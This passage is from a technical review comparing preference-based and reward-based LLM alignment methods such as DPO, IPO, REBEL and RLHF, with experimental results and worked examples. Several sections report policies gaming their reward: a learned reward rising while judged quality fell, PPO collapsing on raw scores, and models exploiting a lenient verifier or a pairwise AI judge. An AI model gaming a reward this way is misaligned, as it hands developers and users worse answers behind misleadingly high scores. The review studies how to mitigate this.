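| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.1518 | 0.1904 | 0.1889 | 0.2005 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.1294 | 0.1493 | 0.1488 | 0.1556 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.1598 | 0.1898 | 0.1884 | 0.1893 |
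| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1348 | 0.1465 | 0.1466 | 0.1470 |

DPO and REBEL are nearly tied, with a difference that never exceeds 5% of DPO's improvement over the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, their length-adjusted win rates are within two percentage points in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO wins 38.8% of comparisons and REBEL wins 31.5%.

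QRPO clearly leads on both Llama datasets but not with Mistral. Its basic form optimises a preference score, as explained earlier, so its lead is not evidence for optimising rewards rather than preferences, even though Matrenok and colleagues present it as a method that uses the full reward signal.

On Magpie-Air, the signal was even cruder because Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from a single reference response. The estimate was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise. QRPO's best result with Llama therefore came from one yes-or-no comparison for each training response. On UltraFeedback they used three reference responses, which allowed four possible values. QRPO also fits each response separately, while DPO fits the difference between two, and this might explain QRPO's lead.

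### Length bias

Hard labels could reintroduce length bias, the tendency to favour long answers regardless of their quality, and average reward doesn't reveal this. ArmoRM's developers designed its scores to counteract the bias. Matrenok and colleagues compared the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air and found that the implicit rewards of DPO and SimPO, another preference method, still rose with answer length. REBEL and QRPO showed much less of this trend. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's correction for length is lost when its scores are converted to binary preferences.

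A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the longer answer wins seven out of ten pairs by 0.1 and loses the other three by 0.5. Being longer then changes the reward by an average of

$$\frac{7(0.1)-3(0.5)}{10}=-0.08.$$

If a policy can detect only which answer is longer, the squared loss on reward differences trains it to prefer shorter answers, with an implicit reward difference of −0.08 between the longer and the shorter answer. Hard-label DPO uses only the longer answer's seven wins and three losses. It fits a difference of about +0.85, as in the earlier politeness example, so the policy learns to write longer answers. No positive KL coefficient reverses this sign, so the mistake is a shape error. Soft labels avoid it because they give the longer answer an average win probability of 48%, which again leads to a fitted difference of −0.08.

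REBEL's result fits this explanation, but QRPO's does not. On Magpie-Air, QRPO also trained on binary comparisons and still showed little length bias. The models also differed in their hyperparameters, because each was the best one for its method. The loss of information in hard labels is therefore only one possible cause.

### Rewards that do not come from preferences

Flet-Berliac and colleagues expected CoPG's advantage to be larger for rewards not trained on preferences. Matrenok and colleagues tested one such reward, the share of test cases that a program passes on LeetCode coding problems. The starting model, Llama 8B, passed 20.9% of the tests. DPO raised this to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and QRPO to 32.7%.

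REBEL does worse than DPO, even though REBEL's squared loss uses the size of the difference in pass rate and DPO uses only which of two programs is better. QRPO's lead over DPO is small compared with the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. Both results weaken the case for Matrenok and colleagues' conclusion that preference-based methods lose useful information on this task.

Scores can still be more convenient. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, adapted CoPG to train a model that writes instructions for a second model, whose answers a third model rates from 1 to 10. They chose CoPG partly because it accepts any numerical reward, including these discrete ratings. Such ratings often produce ties. A preference dataset has to drop tied pairs or pick an arbitrary winner, whereas CoPG uses a target gap of zero.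 Alazraki and colleagues also write that CoPG converges faster than DPO and IPO, but they give no measurements to support this.

### Which comparisons isolate the bias

DPO and reinforcement learning often give different results for reasons unrelated to the bias of preference objectives. To isolate the bias, an experiment has to use the same responses, reward model and form of loss throughout, and change only whether the loss uses the size of the reward difference.

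| Comparison | Same stored responses | Same form of loss | Higher average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPG and IPO (Flet-Berliac and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, squared | CoPG |
| Soft-label and hard-label DPO (Sun and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, logistic | Equal on 8B, hard labels slightly ahead on 70B |
| CoPG and DPO (Flet-Berliac and colleagues) | Yes | No | CoPG |
| Squared loss and DPO (Sun and colleagues) | Yes | No | DPO |
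| REBEL and DPO (Matrenok and colleagues) | Not always | No | Nearly tied |
| Online and offline training (Sun and colleagues) | No | Yes | Online |

Only the first two comparisons meet all the conditions, and their results differ. CoPG's lead over IPO suggests that discarding the size of reward differences does harm under a squared loss. The comparison between soft and hard labels suggests that it does little or no harm under a logistic loss, unless Sun and colleagues set $\eta$ so high that the soft labels were practically hard. Neither comparison measures regret on $J$ at a fixed $\beta$, so neither directly estimates preference bias.

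#### Fresh responses

Many comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning also change where the responses come from. Sun and colleagues trained the same losses on stored and fresh responses, which separates this effect from that of the loss. With soft labels and four responses per prompt, training on fresh responses (online training) raised the average reward by about 0.13 on both models, more than four times the largest difference they found between hard and soft labels. Online training also gave the judge new responses to score, so the gain reflects extra information as well as a better match to the policy.

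Repeated rounds of offline training had a similar effect. After each round, Sun and colleagues made the trained policy the new reference and sampled new pairs from it. DPO's average reward on the 8B model rose from 5.512 after the first round to 5.746 after the third, higher than any single-round result for that model. Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, so part of this increase probably comes from a change of scale.

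*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) provides similar evidence without generating new responses, using preference pairs originally collected for a different series of models. Fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers and then running DPO from that checkpoint gave the most stable training of the variants tested, with the lowest final loss and the highest accuracy at ranking pairs. However, these results measure how well the model fits the pairs, and the summarisation test showed that output can get worse even when the loss looks good.

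#### Coverage of good responses

Fresh responses are not always better than stored ones. On Magpie-Air, most of the methods that Matrenok and colleagues tested did best when they trained directly on the stored responses, which came from a stronger model than the ones being trained. On UltraFeedback, where the stored responses were of lower quality, most methods did best with new samples from the starting model instead.

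This pattern fits the explanation that the data must cover responses worth imitating. In a comparison of online reinforcement learning with offline DPO, a difference in coverage may look like a bias in DPO's objective.

Which responses work better for training also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With QRPO on Magpie-Air and a coefficient of 0.1, responses from the starting model gave better results than the stored responses from the stronger model. With a coefficient of 0.003, the stored responses gave the best results overall, because the weak penalty let the policy move far enough to benefit from them.

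#### Learning a reward and learning a policy

Another explanation is that the reward may be easier to learn than the policy. Shi and colleagues connect this to the generation–verification gap, the idea that it can be easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The reward model can then be accurate while the policy is too weak to represent $\pi^*$, the case described earlier where RLHF has the advantage. The opposite is possible too. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT work used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, so the reward model may have been the weaker of the two.

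When the policy is the weaker model, better sampling doesn't always help DPO. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of it, one further from the reference policy and one closer to it. With this sampler and exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, the gradient of DPO's loss approximates the gradient of $J$. The approximation is poor when the rewards are large or the policy fits them badly. They also give a numerical example where the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$, and online DPO with PILAF still does worse than RLHF. The example uses unlimited data and exact probabilities, so neither hard labels nor a shortage of labels can explain the gap.

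Sun and colleagues also tested the case where a developer has no access to the judge and has to learn the reward. They trained a new reward model on the labelled pairs and used it for online training. The resulting policies improved on the starting model by at most 0.071 at 8B and 0.034 at 70B, compared with 0.219 and 0.336 for offline DPO on the same labels. During training, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, which is reward hacking. An error in the reward model can therefore lower a policy's score by far more than any difference these experiments attribute to the choice between scores and labels.

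### What laboratories have used

Laboratories used both approaches, according to public accounts from 2024 and early 2025. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO at a KL coefficient of 0.1, sampling new responses and updating the reference policy in each round. Nvidia used the soft-label form of RPO on stored pairs for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, and presented it as an improvement on DPO because it accounts for how much better the preferred response is. Nvidia used RLOO for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, and DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model. These models are too old to show which losses the leading laboratories use now.

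Sun and colleagues recommend several rounds of online training, preferably with their soft-label loss, for developers who have a strong reward model or a program that can verify answers. They found this loss more stable than RLOO, which crashed in several of their 70B runs. For developers who rely on human annotators, they recommend several rounds of offline training with newly labelled pairs each time.

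## When are preferences the better target?

Preference bias measures how far a policy ends up from the maximiser of $J$, so it is a fault only if $R$ is the right thing to maximise. This is easy to accept when the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. If three programs pass 100%, 95% and 10%, the 85-point gap clearly matters more than the 5-point gap, and a hard label that records both as a win loses information the developer wanted to use. $J$ needs rewards whose gaps have meaningful sizes, because it trades reward against divergence from the reference policy at a fixed rate.

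Many reward models learn their scores from human comparisons, and researchers still rely on them where no program can check the answer. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses one as the main reward for open-ended tasks. It is less clear what a gap between two of these learned scores means.

### What a gap means in a fitted reward

In a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other. This difference measures how consistently raters prefer one response, not necessarily how much better that response is.

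Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Two medical answers are identical except that one recommends a dangerous dose. A fifth of raters notice and the rest guess, so 60% pick the safe answer. The fitted reward gaps are $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ for the spelling mistake and $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ for the dose. At $\beta=0.5$, the reward optimum multiplies the odds of the correctly spelled answer by 361 and those of the safe answer by 2.25.

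The gap can still be read as a difference in quality if every rater perceives an answer's true quality plus a random error of constant size. Agreement then rises with the difference in quality, and the gap measures that difference in units of the error. But the size of the error varies, because some flaws are harder to see than others, as a wrong dose is harder to see than a spelling mistake.

IPO still treats the spelling mistake as more important, though by a factor of 4.5 instead of 7.3, because with two responses its log-odds shift is proportional to the win probability minus one half. But the charge of bias is weaker if both numbers only express agreement. Log-odds and win probabilities are then two scales for the same thing, and it takes a further argument to show that log-odds are the right one.

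Azar and colleagues start from the preferences and regard the reward as an approximation to them. They argue that RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces comparisons with a score for each response, and it then relies on the reward model to score text from the policy that may be unlike anything the raters saw. DPO avoids the second, and they designed IPO to avoid both. Their position is most convincing when no single score can represent the preferences, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

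The weakness of the preference score $p(y\succ\mu)$ as a goal is that it depends on the opponent $\mu$, so anyone who optimises it has to explain why beating $\mu$'s responses matters. That is easy when $\mu$ is the model now in use and the developer wants users to prefer the new one, but hard when $\mu$ is whatever text happened to be in a dataset.

### Matching preferences instead of maximising them

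In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the biased objective is KL-penalised reward maximisation. They hold that a policy should match the reward model's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer one response to another, a policy choosing between the two should give the preferred one 60% of the time. They have in mind cases where opinion is divided, such as a restaurant chain asking whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. If 51% of customers preferred one dish, maximising reward with no penalty would always recommend it.

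For two responses and $\beta=1$, let $q$ be the probability that the reward model prefers the first and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy's probability of giving it. The reward optimum gives the first response with probability

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,q}{p_{\text{ref}}\,q+(1-p_{\text{ref}})(1-q)}.$$

With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.1$ and $q=0.6$, the policy gives the response with probability $0.06/0.42$, or about 0.14, even though most people prefer it, because the reference policy rarely gave it. The policy's probability would be 0.6 only if the reference probability were one half. If the reference probability is 0 or 1, it stays there whatever people prefer, and Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

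For random pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B, they found that the reference probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that response length is the cause, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

IPO matches preferences less closely here than reward maximisation does. It adds only $0.6-0.5=0.1$ to the log-odds of the response, which by our calculation raises its probability from 10% to 10.9%. So optimising preferences and matching them are different goals, and the argument of Xiao and colleagues does not support IPO.

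Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's responses are. The objective becomes the average of $R(y)-\log\pi(y)$, and its maximiser is proportional to $e^{R(y)}$, which matches the Bradley–Terry preference for every pair. But the reference policy had kept the text readable. Without it, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produced outputs with a perplexity of 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF (a high perplexity means the model finds each next token hard to predict). Almost all possible strings are meaningless, and the reward model had not learned to score them.

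A conditional version keeps the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and applies the KL penalty to the rest. Divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, the outputs had lower entropy than those of ordinary RLHF in all 18 settings in the two results tables, even though the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on the more likely responses.

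Matching is a sensible goal when people disagree because their tastes differ, but when they disagree because some of them are wrong, a matching policy copies the mistakes. In the medical example, it would recommend the dangerous dose 40% of the time.

#### Learning the distribution of an ideal model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) generalises the idea of matching. It assumes that an ideal language model exists and that people tend to prefer the response this model would give more often:

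$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y)^\gamma}{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y)^\gamma+\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y')^\gamma},\qquad \gamma>0.$$

Alignment then means estimating the distribution $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ from comparisons. Taking log-odds shows that $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ acts as the reward, so $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ is proportional to $e^{R/\gamma}$. Xiao and colleagues target this distribution with $\gamma=1$.

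The paper objects that most proofs about RLHF show only that it reaches the optimum of its own objective, without justifying that optimum. It also objects that the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ cannot fade to zero as data accumulate, as a regulariser's normally does in machine learning, without making the policy deterministic. If $\beta$ stays above zero, the reference policy keeps distorting the result however much data there is. The paper proposes adding $\gamma$ times the policy's entropy to the average reward, so that the KL penalty can fade without the policy becoming deterministic. The error of the resulting estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons.

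This objection applies only to the penalty's role in making up for scarce data. The penalty also guards against the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text, which more comparisons from the same source may not fix.

The assumption about preferences is also strong. Suppose an ideal model answers a question with a bare "Yes" 10% of the time and with an explanation the other 90%, spread evenly over a thousand wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.09%, so at $\gamma=1$ the assumption implies that people prefer the bare "Yes" to any given explanation 99% of the time. A smaller $\gamma$ lowers this figure, to 62% at $\gamma=0.1$. But $\gamma$ is a hyperparameter, and the target depends heavily on it. If 60% of raters prefer one of two responses, the ideal model gives that response rather than the other 60% of the time at $\gamma=1$ and 98% of the time at $\gamma=0.1$.

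Kim and colleagues also treat alignment as distribution learning in their analysis of online DPO. They call this view stricter but arguably more natural than reward maximisation, because a policy can have a high average reward even when it has collapsed onto a few responses. Their target distribution keeps the reference policy, though, and is exactly $\pi^*$. They also prove that learning from exact reward differences is faster than learning from sampled labels, since it avoids the noise. Treating alignment as distribution learning therefore doesn't settle the choice between rewards and preferences, which depends on the distribution one wants to learn.

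### Raters who want different things

A fitted reward also does not show who disagreed with whom. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes several types of user, each with its own reward and Bradley–Terry preferences. It proposes training a single policy for all of them by maximising the average of the types' rewards under the usual KL penalty.

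They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards always give a definite ranking. Under a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type", adding 10 to all of one type's rewards could change the ranking, even though no comparison would reveal the addition. Among weighted sums, they choose the plain average because unequal weights would need special justification.

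DPO does not maximise this average. It still ranks responses by preference score, but now with a random rater in each comparison. Voting theory calls this a Borda count. One of their examples has three equally common types of rater, who judge short, medium and long summaries. The last column is this report's own calculation, with all three summaries equally common in the data.

| Summary | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Reward, type C | Average reward | Preference score |
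|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest preference score, because two of the three types mildly prefer it to a short one and type B's strong objection counts as little more than one vote. The reversal is tiny, and DPO fails here mostly because its policy doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives each length almost exactly a third of the probability, while the optimum for the average reward gives 37% to short, 26% to medium and 37% to long.

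More labels would not help. A second population in which everybody has the same rewards, 0.013 for medium summaries and 0 for the others, would produce the same win rates for every pair as the three types do. The medium summary is the best choice in that population but the worst in the original one, and no method can tell from anonymous labels which population produced them. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information about the annotators.

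When raters have different preferences, the result DPO converges to also depends on which responses are compared. In another example, with two types of rater and three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited labels.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards estimated for each group of respondents. Changing the sampling distribution could change the ranking by preference score in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. But the surveys didn't measure how strongly anyone felt. The rewards come from a formula that converts choice frequencies into scores.

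#### What knowing the raters buys

If somebody from every type labels each pair, the average reward becomes learnable. Consider only the pairs on which all types agree. Write $d_u$ for type $u$'s reward difference between the two responses. The odds that the unanimous verdict favours the first response are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)}=e^{\sum_u d_u},$$

so they depend only on the sum of the differences, and DPO with a rescaled coefficient recovers the average. For short against medium summaries the sum is $-1+3-1=1$, and unanimous verdicts favour the short one by 2.7 to 1.

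All three types agree on this pair only 9% of the time, so this approach discards most of the labels for it. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with three simulated types, and the policy's agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% under ordinary DPO to 71.7%. But they redrew the labels for each pair until the types agreed, so the test doesn't measure the effect of losing the discarded labels. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

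One weakness of the average is that it gives more weight to people who choose very consistently, because each type's reward is also a log-odds. Type A's gap of 4 means that A picks a long summary over a short one 98% of the time, but not necessarily that A cares four times as much as someone with a gap of 1. A preference score gives every rater one vote per comparison, which some will think fairer. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is social and political. They add that sometimes no reward function may exist, in which case the objective has to be defined in terms of choice probabilities.

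### Limiting what one wrong score can earn

Another argument for preferences applies when $R$ is the goal but the reward model may be wrong. A win probability can't exceed 1, so no single error in the reward model can raise the objective by very much.

Suppose a good answer has a reward of 2 and a bad one should have a reward of 1, but something in the bad answer makes the reward model score it 20. The table gives the limiting policies at $\beta=0.5$, except in the last column. There, IPO has a lower coefficient, chosen so that its policy on the correctly scored pair matches the reward optimum.

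| Case | Reward optimum | IPO, coefficient 0.5 | IPO, coefficient 0.116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores, equal reference probabilities: good answer | 88% | 61% | 88% |
| Faulty score, equal reference probabilities: bad answer | almost 100% | 73% | 99% |
| Faulty score, bad answer one in a million under the reference: bad answer | almost 100% | 0.0003% | 0.008% |

When both answers are common, most of the protection IPO seems to offer comes from scale error, and tuning the coefficient removes it. The bound matters when the exploit is rare. The reward optimum multiplies the bad answer's odds by $e^{36}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$, so the answer's initial probability hardly matters. IPO with the tuned coefficient multiplies the odds by 76. Exploits of a reward model are often rare under the reference policy, so this protection could be valuable in practice.

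The arithmetic is the same if the score of 20 is right, because a bounded score doesn't distinguish a brilliant answer from one that tricks the reward model. A correct proof that the reference policy finds once in a million attempts would reach only 0.008% under IPO, although it is far better than the usual answer.

#### Training on win probabilities

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with reinforcement learning. Its method, Preference as Reward, replaces the score $R(y)$ with $\sigma(R(y)-R(y_{\text{ref}}))$, where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy's response to the same prompt, and averages this over several reference responses. The average estimates the probability that $y$ beats a response from the reference policy. The method therefore has the same objective as IPO, with the reference policy as the opponent, but computes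 it from explicit scores.

Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts for one epoch. A language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
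| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by its running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Win probability against the reference policy | 70.81% |

Optimising the raw score led to severe reward hacking, and optimising the win probability prevented it. But bounding the reward is evidently not enough on its own, since clipping failed completely. The clipping limits follow the running mean, so they may have risen along with the hacked scores.

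Rescaling the score produced most of the improvement, even though it keeps the proportions of the reward gaps and so doesn't turn rewards into preferences. Shrinking all rewards has much the same effect as raising the KL coefficient, which was only 0.005. In a separate test with the raw score, Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and also got a better win rate. Much of the raw score's failure therefore probably came from its scale.

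Bounding the reward can't have helped much by changing the optimum either. At a coefficient of 0.005, even a 0.5 difference in win probability would shift the log-odds by 100 if training ran to convergence. Fu and colleagues think the benefit comes largely from the critic, PPO's model of expected reward, which learns badly when rewards are very large. This fits their findings that the benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, and less evident with Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse on the raw score. They report little gain in the win rate of the best checkpoint. The main advantage is that developers have more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

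In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train image generators with a modified version of GRPO. They observed that reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and that dividing by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Scores then rise while the images become oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They instead have a judge compare every pair of images in a group, and use each image's win rate as its reward. On their own benchmark, this raised the FLUX.1-dev model's score from 61.30 to 69.46, while the best of the score-based rewards raised it to 63.62.

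That comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward, because the win rates come from a model that reasons about pairs and the scores come from a different model. Win rates also don't remove the amplification. GRPO divides them by their standard deviation too, so eight strictly ordered images get the same eight advantages whether they are nearly identical or very different. The gain depends on the judge ordering similar images better than it scores them, which Wang and colleagues argue is usually true. The bound on win rates adds little here, since GRPO's division already limits the effect of any one score. In a group of eight, a single huge score can get an advantage of at most 2.65, compared with 1.53 for the top win rate in a strict order.

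#### Where a bounded reward fails

Win rates can also make reward hacking worse. In a preliminary experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had an AI judge compare two solutions to a problem, then gave a reward of 1 to the solution the judge preferred and 0 to the other. The policy hacked this reward faster than a reward based on judging each solution separately. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and the policy learned to satisfy those preferences more efficiently from the pairwise reward.

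*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against an automatic check that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds the average acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training. An exploit this common can dominate the policy without an enormous score, so bounding the reward doesn't prevent it, as in the second row of the table of limiting policies.

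### Conditions that favour each target

The score is the better target when differences in it measure something outside the reward model, such as tests passed or money saved, and when it stays accurate on the responses that training will make common. The case for the score is strongest when training aims to produce rare, excellent answers, because a bounded target limits the reward for them.

A win rate is the better target when the scores come from human comparisons, large score gaps are suspect, and the likely exploits are rare under the reference policy. It also needs an opponent that somebody has a reason to beat. A developer who wants each rater to have one vote may also prefer a win rate, but one who wants strong feelings to count needs to know which rater gave which label. Training a policy to give answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them suits questions of taste, where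 giving everyone the majority's answer would be a mistake.

A developer with a reward model can target the win rate without training on winners, by computing $p(y\succ\mu)$ from the scores and using it as the reward in any of the regression losses described earlier. This preserves the difference between a pair on which 60% of raters agree and one on which 95% agree, which hard labels would erase.
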